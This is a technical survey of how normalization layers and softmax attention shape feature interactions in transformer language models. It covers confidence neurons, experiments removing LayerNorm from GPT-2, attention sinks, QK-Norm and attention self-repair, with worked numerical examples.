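The clearest evidence of such use comes from a few neurons in the last MLP layer, called entropy neurons or confidence neurons. Studies of GPT-2 found that these neurons have very large output weights but almost no direct effect on any logit. This was puzzling, because weight decay should shrink large weights that do not improve predictions. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues later worked out what the neurons do in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

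GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Singular value decomposition splits the 768-dimensional space into perpendicular directions and gives each a number for how strongly the matrix responds to it. These numbers drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th direction, so a vector can have a very large component in the last dozen or so directions that hardly affects the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions the effective null space of the unembedding, and confidence neurons write almost exclusively into it.

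When a confidence neuron becomes active, it makes the final vector longer without changing what the unembedding reads from it. The final normalization then divides by a larger number, and all the logits shrink by the same factor. Suppose that the vector has length 40 and that three candidate tokens have logits of 5, 2.5 and 0. The neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 30. The total length rises to √(40² + 30²) = 50, so every logit falls to 40/50 of its value:

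| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Probability before | 91.8% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Logit after | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability after | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident in the first token. Entropy (−Σ p ln p over the tokens) measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, and here it rises from 0.30 to 0.44. Direct logit attribution would assign the neuron no effect because it holds the denominator fixed.

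To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through the denominator, Stolfo and colleagues set its activation to its average value and recorded the absolute change in loss. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. They call the average change the total effect, TE. They then repeated the ablation with the final denominator held at its original value, which gave the direct effect, DE. The share that depends on normalization is

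1 − DE/TE

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small was about equal to their direct effect, which excludes changes through the normalization denominator. For six confidence neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect. The share of the effect that passed through the denominator was around 80 per cent for confidence neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia and Gemma models. This share is approximate because it is calculated from average absolute changes, and a direct change can partly cancel a change through the denominator.

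Differences in architecture and training may explain why the share varies between models. One candidate is dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout and found that the version with dropout had a more pronounced null space in its unembedding.

On real text, the strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model's prediction is right and preventing a very large loss when the model is confident and wrong. Its effect is greatest on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues presented 100-token passages twice in a row. The model becomes very confident during the second copy because induction heads, a type of attention head, find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. When the researchers capped the neuron's activation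 at its average from the first copy, the output entropy fell by up to 70 per cent, compared with up to 20 per cent in natural text with repeated phrases.

They also traced the source of the neuron's activation by forcing three induction heads to attend only to the first token. The neuron's activation during the second copy then fell close to its level during the first copy. Attention heads in the middle of the model therefore help set the activation of a last-layer neuron, and that neuron rescales every logit through the denominator. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether such neurons regulate copying from context more generally.

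Confidence neurons may not account for every difference in confidence between models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same confidence neurons, with very similar weights, in base models and their further-trained versions. The paper concludes that these neurons cannot explain why the two versions differ in confidence. But it compared only the neurons' weights, so the same neurons could still be more active in one version than in the other, which would change the denominator.

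### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If a trained model relies on normalization, replacing the denominator with a constant should raise the loss. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried this with GPT-2 Small. An average value seemed a plausible substitute because the standard deviation σ of the residual stream at a given layer varies little between ordinary positions, though it is much larger at the first token and at end-of-text tokens. When an average was used in all the layers at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, and further training did not fix this. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8.

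Replacing the normalization layers a few at a time, with further training in between, did work. Heimersheim's best model reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its normalization.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each LayerNorm with

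FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ̄ + β

where σ̄ is the average of σ over the tokens in a batch of text, fixed at the moment of replacement. Since σ̄ no longer depends on x, the whole operation folds into the next layer's weights.

They first replaced the normalizations before the MLP layers, from the first block to the last. Next they replaced those that feed the attention layers' queries and keys, then those that feed the values, and left the model's final normalization for last. Each attention layer normally has one normalization for all three, but splitting it made training more stable. In GPT-2 Small, they made the first replacement at step 20 of 300, the others every two or three steps, and the last at step 104. In GPT-2 XL, the replacements ran from step 50 to step 722.

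The researchers also added an auxiliary training loss that penalizes positions whose σ at the final normalization differs from the average, to encourage the model to keep σ even enough for one constant to fit every position. As a control, they gave copies of the models the same amount of extra training with LayerNorm in place and without the auxiliary loss. The table gives the losses on a version of the Pile that leaves out texts containing tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data.

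| Model | Original | Control with LayerNorm | LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The loss rose by 0.03 to 0.10 compared with the original models. Some of this increase came from the extra training, which also made the controls worse on this text. Relative to the controls, the removal raised the loss by about 0.06 in the two smaller models, 0.01 in GPT-2 Large and 0.02 in GPT-2 XL. Training for longer did not eliminate this difference.

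On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original, although the median loss hardly changed. Three of the 10,000 texts caused the increase. In each, the problem started right after a line break, when the next token was a form feed, a tab or another line break in a combination missing from the fine-tuning data. The loss on single tokens then reached the millions. The original model's final normalization prevents this by giving the vector a nearly fixed length, which limits the size of every logit. With a constant denominator, the logits grow in proportion to the vector, without limit.

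### Effects on interpretability methods

Without LayerNorm, direct logit attribution is exact, because a changing denominator is its only source of error. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the error was 49 per cent in the original model, 58 per cent in the control and zero in the model without LayerNorm.

The formula for self-repair shows how an error of 49 per cent can arise even though removing one small component barely changes the denominator. If removing a head lowers the denominator by 1 per cent, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.15. This increase is negligible relative to the logit, but it is half the direct effect of a head that contributes 0.3. Treating the denominator as constant can therefore be a good approximation for the output as a whole but a poor one for the effect of a single head.

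Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching more accurate. This surprised Baroni and colleagues, because Nanda had singled out LayerNorm, whose gradient ignores any change along the current vector, as an especially troublesome source of error. They tested attribution patching on the residual stream with 480 prompts like "John gave the bag to". Compared with the control, removing LayerNorm changed the accuracy score by −0.026 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. The researchers conclude that the method's errors probably come from the remaining nonlinearities, which are the attention softmax, the products inside attention and the MLP neurons. The test covered a single task in the smallest model, so LayerNorm could still be a major source of error elsewhere.

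Removing LayerNorm also changed the models' activations. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3 with LayerNorm, but stays between 300 and 500 throughout the model without it. The auxiliary loss encourages this change, but it also occurred in runs without that loss. The result fits the view that large activations at the first token work mainly through the denominator, since they can't have that effect once the denominator is constant. Attention sinks declined much less, with the proportion of heads that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention falling from 55 to 45 per cent. This is consistent with the finding of Chen and colleagues that sinks can persist when massive activations shrink.

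Confidence neurons stopped working in GPT-2 Medium when LayerNorm was removed. Baroni and colleagues found the same three neurons before and after the removal, still with large weights. In the original model, setting all three to their average activation lowered the output entropy by more than 3 per cent and changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent. In the model without LayerNorm, doing the same changed neither the entropy nor the loss. This strongly supports the mechanism that Stolfo and colleagues proposed, because the neurons and their weights were still there and only the changing denominator was missing.

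The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average output entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original GPT-2 Medium, and its calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing three confidence neurons can't explain all of this, since entropy fell by almost 12 per cent and removing those neurons from the original model lowers it by little more than 3 per cent. Some of the difference may also come from the extra training. In GPT-2 XL, for which the researchers also report the control, entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.358 in the control and 2.381 without LayerNorm.

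### Dispensable or unused?

Baroni and colleagues infer from the small loss gaps that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Heimersheim had already concluded from GPT-2 Small that the common practice of treating denominators as constants probably does not hide important behaviour.

GPT-2 Small needed only 300 training steps, or about 157 million tokens, to adapt to the removal of all its normalizations. If most predictions had depended on a complicated computation by the changing denominators, the model would have had to rebuild that computation elsewhere from very little data. More likely, there was no such computation.

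Low loss after fine-tuning shows that a network of this kind can do without normalization, but it doesn't show that the original network leaves the denominator unused. Fine-tuning lets every weight adapt, and the internal changes show that the weights did. The vectors at the first token lost their great length, and the auxiliary loss trained the model to make σ more even, which is what lets a constant replace it. The original network does use the denominator in at least one case, the confidence neurons.

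Heimersheim found that the original weights fail with constant denominators. The model might fail because it computes something useful with the denominator, but it might also fail because errors accumulate. GPT-2 Small contains 25 normalizations, and dividing by a slightly wrong number at each one could push later layers further and further outside the range of inputs they saw in training. The finding also doesn't test the usual form of freezing, which keeps the denominator that each position had on a particular prompt instead of replacing it with an average.

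Average loss also misses some of what normalization does. In GPT-2 Medium, disabling the three confidence neurons produced a relative change in entropy about thirty times as large as the relative change in loss. In GPT-2 XL, a median over thousands of texts did not reflect three catastrophic failures. Even a small average difference can matter. Heimersheim used scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and training data, to estimate that shrinking the 117-million-parameter model to 93 million parameters would produce a loss gap of 0.05.

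The results are consistent if normalization affects the model's choice of next token only slightly and its confidence more. Holding the final denominator constant loses little when a researcher is studying why a model preferred one token to another, because dividing all logits by the same number keeps their order. But it can remove from the analysis the reason the model was 90 per cent sure rather than 60.

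### Later removals and replacements

More recent work treats the final normalization separately from the others. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade normalization out gradually with a gate g that falls from 1 to 0 during training:

output = g × RMSNorm(x) + (1 − g) × c × (γ̃ ⊙ x)

Here c is a constant that makes the two branches match as closely as possible when the fading begins, and γ̃ is a learned gain. All the chosen layers fade together, so there is no need to choose an order for removing them. In models of 1 to 30 million parameters trained from scratch on simple stories, fading out every normalization except the final one raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 per cent. In GPT-2 XL the same procedure gave a loss of 2.384 on the filtered Pile, compared with 2.382 for the control.

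The final normalization is harder to remove because it keeps the length of the last vector from affecting the logits, so the model can't lower its loss by making that vector longer. Without it, if the correct token already has the highest logit, doubling the vector's length doubles all the logits, which raises the correct token's probability and lowers the loss. Training therefore keeps pushing the length up. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed the final normalization without a substitute, the logits grew rapidly. A penalty that pulls the length of the last vector toward a fixed target largely suppressed this growth.

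Their models also avoided the failure of GPT-2 XL on the unfiltered Pile. Their loss there was 2.53 with the final normalization and 2.65 without it, so removing LayerNorm doesn't inevitably cause the failure. The fixed target may be part of the reason, since the auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues only pulls positions toward the current average, which can drift. But the two methods differ in other ways too, and no experiment isolates the cause.

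Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 normalizations from a model of GPT-2 Small's size, which increased its loss by only 0.0087. The model was also unusual in that its attention layers used sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can give positions a weight of exactly zero. The removal involved 5,000 additional training steps, which may have offset some of the increase in loss.

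Somani's aim was to prove statements about circuits mathematically, and removing the final normalization makes one such proof simple. Let m be the gap between the logits of the chosen token and a rival, and let u and v be their unembedding vectors. If every coordinate of the last residual vector may change by at most ε, the chosen token is certain to stay ahead of the rival exactly when

m > ε × (|u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + …)

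The formula is this short because, without the final denominator, the logits are linear in the last vector.

Another approach is to train without normalization from the start. Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed Dynamic Tanh, the function that Qiu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues tested. It replaces normalization with

γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

where α is a learned number and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. With no shared denominator, a feature can affect another only if the two overlap in some coordinates. The function is still nonlinear, however. As Baroni and colleagues point out, it is one whose role in the model nobody yet understands. It also gives individual coordinates a special status, because rotating the residual stream would change the result. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) continues the search for functions of this type.

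Zhu and colleagues reported that Dynamic Tanh performed about as well as normalization in large language and vision models. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) found that its effect depends on the amount of training data and the size of the model. In a model with 64 million parameters, Dynamic Tanh lowered the loss on new text by 27 per cent after training on 1 million tokens, but raised it by 19 per cent after training on 118 million. In a model with 3.8 billion parameters, it raised the loss by 28 per cent.

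Verma argues that the flat ends of the tanh function limit what the network can represent, which helps when there is so little data that an ordinary model memorizes it. The smallest LayerNorm model reached a loss of 0.12 on its 1 million training tokens but 9.4 on new text, while the Dynamic Tanh version reached 2.5 on the training tokens and 6.8 on new text. With that little data, about half of the activations lay on the flat parts of the curve, compared with 23 per cent when there was more data. All of Verma's models trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, about a tenth of the usual recommendation, so the results don't contradict those of Zhu and colleagues at large scale. Dynamic Tanh was also less reliable in a Llama-style architecture, where two of six training runs failed to learn.

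## How softmax attention makes features compete

Normalization makes a feature's effect depend on the other features at its position. Attention makes it depend on features at other positions too, in three ways. First, an attention score is a product of query-side and key-side features, so a feature on one side affects the score only in combination with a feature on the other. Second, the attention weights of one query sum to one, so the weight on each position also depends on the scores of the other positions. Third, softmax saturates, so a small rise in a score hardly changes a weight that is already close to zero or one.

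### Partners

Let feature i have magnitude aᵢ at the query position t, and let feature j have magnitude a′ⱼ at the key position u. If we leave out biases and position encoding and fold the gains of the normalization into the matrices, the score is

score(t, u) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ a′ⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dⱼ) / (σ(t) σ(u))

Training fixes the number in brackets for every pair of features, and a pair adds nothing to the score if either feature is absent. A head like the one Elhage and colleagues found can therefore attend to "keep" from "in" and "at" without attending to it from every word. With 200 active features at each position, a score is a sum over 40,000 pairs, and some newer methods explain attention by looking for the pairs that contribute most.

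### The derivative of softmax

Now keep the query fixed. Let zⱼ be its score for position j, let Z be the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all visible positions, and let sⱼ = exp(zⱼ)/Z be the attention weight. Taking logarithms gives

log sⱼ = zⱼ − log Z

If only the score z_k changes, the first term on the right changes only when j and k are the same position. The derivative of log Z is exp(z_k)/Z, which is s_k. Multiplying by sⱼ turns the derivative of log sⱼ into the derivative of sⱼ:

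dsⱼ/dz_k = sⱼ (1[j=k] − s_k)

Here 1[j=k] equals 1 when j and k are the same position and 0 otherwise. As the score at position k increases, that position's weight rises at the rate s_k(1 − s_k), and every other weight falls at the rate sⱼs_k. These changes add up to zero. The other weights all shrink by the same fraction, so the largest of them fall the most.

A feature usually changes many scores at once. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) gives the first-order result for that case. If each score changes by a small amount δzⱼ, then

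change in sⱼ ≈ sⱼ (δzⱼ − Σₖ s_k δz_k)

The sum is the average change in score, weighted by attention. A position gains weight only if its score rises by more than this average. If two positions have weights of 0.5 each and their scores rise by 0.1 and 0.3, the average rise is 0.2, so the first position loses about 0.05 of weight even though its score rose.

The head's output also depends on where the weight moves. If two positions hold the same content, shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the output, so a test that changes one score at a time can miss a redundant position.

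### One rise, three results

Suppose a feature adds 1 to the score of the first of three positions. The table shows how this changes that position's attention weight for three sets of starting scores.

| Scores before | First weight before | First weight after | Rise | Estimate from the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.844 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| (2, 5, 0) | 0.047 | 0.118 | 0.071 | 0.045 |
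| (8, 1, 0) | 0.9988 | 0.9995 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 |

The scores in the first two rows differ only at the second position. Raising that score from 1 to 5 cuts the feature's effect by more than half. In the third row, the first position already has nearly all the weight, so the feature can barely increase it.

The derivative s(1 − s) is largest, at 0.25, when a position has half the weight, and it approaches zero as the weight nears 0 or 1. It gives accurate estimates only for small changes in the score. Suppose that in the third row one feature supplies 6 of the first position's score of 8. Removing it returns the scores to (2, 1, 0) and lowers the weight from 0.999 to 0.665, a drop of 0.33. Multiplying the derivative by 6 gives a drop of 0.0075, about 45 times too small. Gradient-based attribution would therefore rate this feature as almost irrelevant to the attention weight, even though the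 weight depends heavily on it.

The odds of a position are its weight divided by the combined weight of all the others. Adding 1 to its score always multiplies these odds by e, or about 2.72, so the rise has the same proportional effect on the odds in all three rows. In the first row, the odds go from 1.99 to 5.40. The ratio between any two weights likewise depends only on the difference between their scores. Softmax preserves these relative quantities in the same way that normalization preserves the ratios between features at one position. But the head adds up contents in proportion to the weights themselves, so the effect on later layers depends on how much the weights change, which varies between rows.

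### More positions, more rivals

A position's attention weight depends on the number of other positions as well as their scores. If one position scores 5 and all the others score 0, it gets 94 per cent of the weight with 10 others, 60 per cent with 100, 13 per cent with 1,000 and only 1.5 per cent with 10,000. To keep the same weight, its score would have to rise by 2.3 every time the number of other positions grew tenfold. A feature magnitude that is large enough to direct attention in a short prompt can therefore be too small in a long one.

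*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) tested for this effect on BABILong, a benchmark that hides facts in long, unrelated text. The supporting fact stayed the same while the background grew from 0 to 4,000 tokens. The average loss on the answer rose in all four models tested, and more tokens received more attention than the supporting ones. The paper describes this as consistent with competition. The result doesn't prove that softmax is the cause, since extra text can also mislead a model through its content.

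Linear attention, a faster alternative to softmax attention, drops the shared denominator, so contributions from past positions accumulate. Other positions no longer reduce the weight of a relevant position, but their contents still add to the output. As *Don't Read Everything* (2026) explains, relevant items can still be obscured by the volume of everything stored.

Some current models reduce the number of entries that compete in the softmax. *DeepSeek-V4* describes layers that merge the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry. In some of these layers, a separate scoring step picks a fixed number of entries, and the softmax runs over those entries and a window of recent tokens. A feature in such a model may have no effect because its entry was not selected, even if the entry's attention score would have been high.

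### Changes that cancel

Softmax ignores any amount that all scores share. Adding c to every score multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and the factor cancels:

exp(zⱼ + c) / Σₖ exp(z_k + c) = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

Softmax gives the scores (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) identical attention weights. A query-side feature that adds 5 to every score therefore doesn't change the weights, even though it contributes more to each score than all the other features together. This happens when the keys differ only in directions orthogonal to the feature's contribution to the query.

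Some models add a learned vector, called a key bias, to every key. Its dot product with the query is the same at every position, and *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) concludes that the key bias is redundant. A query bias does have an effect, because its dot product with the keys varies by position.

A feature's contribution to a single score therefore has no meaning by itself. A contribution of 5 may be decisive if other positions get 0 but irrelevant if they also get 5. Similarly, when Elhage and colleagues read QK circuits directly from the weights, they note that the entries aren't comparable between different queries and that there is no clearly right way to normalize them.

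*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the attention weights, but multiplying every score by the same positive factor changes how sharply attention concentrates. For example, doubling the scores (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) raises the first weight from 0.67 to 0.87, and halving the original scores to (1, 0.5, 0) lowers it to 0.51.

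### Positions and features

Softmax and normalization both divide by a shared quantity. Normalization rescales the features within one position, so a growing feature weakens the others there. Softmax divides attention weight between positions, so a feature that raises its own position's score makes the head copy more of everything the OV circuit reads there. When the first weight in the example rises from 0.665 to 0.844, everything copied from that position grows by 27 per cent, including features that did not raise the score, and everything copied from the other two positions shrinks by 53 per cent.

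Normalization divides everything a layer reads at a position by the same σ, so it affects all heads at once. In the attention softmax, positions compete for weight separately in each head and for each query, so a position can lose nearly all its weight in one head and keep it in another.

They also compound, because both σ(t) and σ(u) appear in the score. If a feature that the head's query matrix doesn't read grows at the query position until σ(t) doubles, then, ignoring biases, every score for that query halves. The first weight in the example falls from 0.67 to 0.51, so the head becomes less selective even though the feature favours no position. If the same thing happens at a key position, only the scores for that position shrink.

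### Attention sinks

Because its weights must sum to one, an attention head can't give every position a weight near zero. Many heads respond to a specific pattern that most queries don't contain, and their weight still has to go somewhere. In trained models, a large share goes to the first token, whatever it is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which named the phenomenon, averaged the attention of the 4,096th token over 256 texts. In all but the two lowest layers, the first token often received more than half. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement in a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7 per cent of the attention averaged over all layers and 83 per cent in one layer.

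The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are shorter vectors than those of other tokens. Its key still gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Because its value vector is short, a head with 95 per cent of its weight on such a token copies little from it and adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

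The sink acts as a threshold for features at other positions. Suppose the first token is the sink and has a score of 6, a relevant position has 2 and a third position has 0. The relevant position gets 1.8 per cent of the weight. A feature that adds 1 to its score raises this to only 4.7 per cent, while one that adds 6 raises it to 88 per cent. Without the sink, the relevant position would get 88 per cent even without the added feature. Deleting the sink does so much damage because it makes up a large part of the softmax denominator. If it holds 60 per cent of the weight, removing it multiplies every other weight by 2.5.

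Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models must use attention sinks for some tasks. In one such task, each sequence begins with a special start token and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero. In a model with one attention layer, as the worst error on this task approaches zero, the attention weight on the start token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger.

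The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some ordinary position the model puts a fixed share of its attention weight on ordinary tokens. Its output there must be close to zero, so the value matrix must map those tokens to nearly zero. But at the trigger, the output must include information about the tokens' contents, and it passes through the same matrix, which would have removed that information. The weight must therefore go to the start token, whose content is never needed for the output.

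Ran-Milo also showed that attention without a fixed total needs no sink. ReLU attention replaces softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones, so all the weights can be zero. It solves the task exactly, with no weight on the start token at the ordinary positions. In small models trained on the task, sinks formed with softmax and disappeared with ReLU, as the theorems predict. The result for deeper models is weaker because it guarantees a sink only at one position in at least one layer.

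The task is artificial, but some heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo points to one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. Another, in Llama 2 7B, has varied attention patterns on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) offers another explanation, that sinks keep the model from mixing information between positions too much. The explanations are compatible, since a head that copies almost nothing also mixes almost nothing. The paper also found that the sink depends on how the model was trained. If a start token always came first in training, removing it at run time removed the sink. Models trained without a start token formed a slightly weaker sink at whichever token came first.

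### Learned sink terms

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) proposed softmax-1, a modified softmax that lets a head attend nowhere, so that no real token has to absorb unwanted weight. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator, as if there were one more position with a score of 0 and no content. In a GPT-2 model trained with ordinary softmax for comparison, the first token received the most attention in 53 per cent of cases, counting every query in every head.

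Several recent models learn the size of this extra term. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every attention head in these two models has a learned bias in its softmax denominator, which allows it to pay no attention to any token. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the same design. If b is the learned number for a head, the weights are

sⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (Σₖ exp(z_k) + exp(b))

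and their total can be anywhere between 0 and 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this equals ordinary softmax multiplied by a gate:

gate = 1 / (1 + exp(b − log Z))

The gate is close to 1 when log Z is well above b and close to 0 when log Z is well below b. It scales the whole head's output without changing the ratios between positions.

This weakens the competition but doesn't eliminate it. With scores (2, 1, 0) and b = 2, the weights are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, and the sink term gets the remaining 0.40. Adding 1 to the first score raises the first weight by 0.24. Two thirds of that increase comes from the sink term and one third from the other two positions. With ordinary softmax, the entire increase would have come from the other two positions.

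A learned sink term also means that softmax attention is no longer invariant to adding a constant to every real score. *Heads of Security* (2026) points out that in gpt-oss, such a shift changes the balance between the tokens and the sink. In the example, adding 5 to every score raises the total weight on real positions from 0.60 to 0.996. A query-side feature that raises all scores equally can therefore switch on the whole head, whereas it would have no effect in an ordinary model. Methods that subtract the average score before comparing positions would miss this effect.

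The sink term in gpt-oss may not replace everything that the first token does. A head that attends to a real token can add a constant vector to the residual stream through that token's value vector, but the sink term has no value vector. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) hypothesizes that gpt-oss still relies on massive activations at the first token for this reason.

### Query-key normalization

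The sharpness of attention also depends on the lengths of the queries and keys. If θ is the angle between a query q and a key k, their dot product is

q·k = |q| |k| cos θ

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization*, distinguish the effect of a query's length from that of a key's length. The length of a query multiplies all its scores by the same factor, so a longer query makes attention sharper. The length of a key multiplies the scores that its position receives from all queries, so a longer key makes the position more prominent for queries that match it. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) found that key lengths in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct vary widely within a layer and that their median grows substantially with depth.

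If these lengths keep growing during training, the scores become very large, softmax saturates and its derivative approaches zero. Query-key normalization, or QK-Norm, prevents this by applying RMSNorm to the queries and keys just before the dot product. Tao and colleagues list OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use it. *DeepSeek-V4* applies the same operation to each head's queries and to the entries that serve as its keys. With QK-Norm, no score in a head with 128 dimensions and gains of 1 can exceed √128, or about 11.3, after the usual division by √128.

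*QK-Normed MLA* (2026) compared QK-Norm with QK-Clip, a method that shrinks the query and key weights whenever the largest attention score passes a limit. In models with 400 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, QK-Norm gave a lower loss than QK-Clip throughout training.

QK-Norm normalizes the query and key vectors, which adds another denominator that features share. Doubling an entire query therefore no longer sharpens attention, though a single feature can still sharpen it by turning the query toward a direction in which the keys differ. Without QK-Norm, a feature that adds the same amount to every score has no effect on attention. With QK-Norm, such a feature can flatten attention because it takes up part of the query's fixed length.

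### A proposal to do without it

Tao and colleagues argue that QK-Norm discards information that models could use. Their first proposition makes the loss precise. Take a query or key of the form ru, where u is a fixed direction vector and r a positive magnitude. RMSNorm would remove r entirely if it weren't for the small constant ε under the square root. Because of ε, the output still changes with r, at the rate

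ε|u| / (r²c + ε)^(3/2)

where c is |u|² divided by the number of dimensions. Once r is large enough for ε to be negligible beside r²c, this rate falls with the cube of r. With their setting of ε = 10⁻⁶ and a vector whose root mean square is 1, the output is about a million times less sensitive to r than it would be without normalization. The learned gain can't restore the information, because it is the same for all tokens.

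Their alternative, QK-MAP, passes the input x of the attention layer through sines and cosines before forming queries and keys:

Φ(x) = [cos(xW_p + b_p), sin(xW_p + b_p)]

q = Φ(x)W_Q, k = Φ(x)W_K, v = xW_V

The matrix W_p and the vector b_p are learned. Since cos² + sin² = 1 for every pair of entries, Φ(x) always has the same length, which keeps the scores within a fixed bound. Changing the magnitude of x changes the pattern of entries in Φ(x) rather than its length. A single sine repeats as its input grows, but a pattern made from many different frequencies rarely repeats as a whole. The version used in the main comparison also adds a learned multiple of x to Φ(x).

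The researchers trained models of five sizes with ordinary attention, QK-Norm and QK-MAP, on the same data and with nearly equal numbers of parameters. QK-MAP had the lowest validation loss at every size:

| Parameters | Ordinary attention | QK-Norm | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| 370 million | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| 760 million | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 1 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
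| 7 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 |

Results on eight question-answering and reasoning tasks were less consistent. QK-MAP had the best average at 7 billion parameters, with 56.8 per cent against 55.9 for ordinary attention and 55.5 for QK-Norm, but it came second at 190 million and 760 million. Its loss advantage over QK-Norm was also much smaller in the three larger models than in the smallest. The largest model was trained on only 20 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter. This is a weak test of QK-Norm, whose main purpose is to keep long training runs stable.

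To test whether models use the lengths of key vectors, Tao and colleagues swapped the lengths between keys at the same position in different texts, without changing their directions. In the smallest models, this raised the loss by 0.188 with ordinary attention and 0.194 with QK-MAP, but only 0.0001 with QK-Norm. The QK-Norm result was almost guaranteed, because QK-Norm had already made the lengths nearly equal.

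In these models, however, QK-Norm fixed only the combined length of the keys of all twelve heads. Each head computes its own softmax, so its attention weights depend on the length of its own key. When the researchers exchanged lengths separately for each head, the loss rose by 0.63 with QK-Norm, compared with 0.77 for ordinary attention and 0.33 for QK-MAP. The QK-Norm model still relied on the lengths in individual heads, which it varied by dividing the fixed total differently among them. A model that normalizes every head separately, as DeepSeek-V4 does for its queries, cannot do this.

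QK-MAP would also make attention harder to analyze in terms of features. In ordinary attention, once the normalization denominators are fixed, a score is a sum of products of feature magnitudes. QK-MAP passes the magnitudes through sines and cosines first, so increasing a feature can raise a score, then lower it, then raise it again. The score no longer splits into one contribution per pair of features, even before softmax.

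## Why testing one attention score at a time misses redundant ones

Text often repeats itself, so an attention head can find the same information at more than one position. If the score of one of these positions falls, softmax shifts weight to the others and the head's output barely changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. It happens within a single softmax, whereas Rushing and Nanda had found that a falling normalization denominator can make up for a lost component.

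A simple example has three positions with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If we remove either of the first two scores, the other position takes all the weight and the output is still 1. If we remove both, the weight goes to the third position and the output falls to 0. Testing one score at a time therefore shows no effect for either of the first two positions, although together they supply the whole output.

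Real attention weights are never exactly zero, but the result is similar. The table shows what happens with the same values when scores drop from 5 to 0 instead of being removed.

| Scores | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 0) | 0.997 | |
| (0, 5, 0) | 0.993 | 0.003 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.993 | 0.003 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.330 |

Lowering both attention scores at once has 50 times the effect of lowering each one separately and adding the two effects. The interaction between the scores is −0.32, which is negative because each position can substitute for the other.

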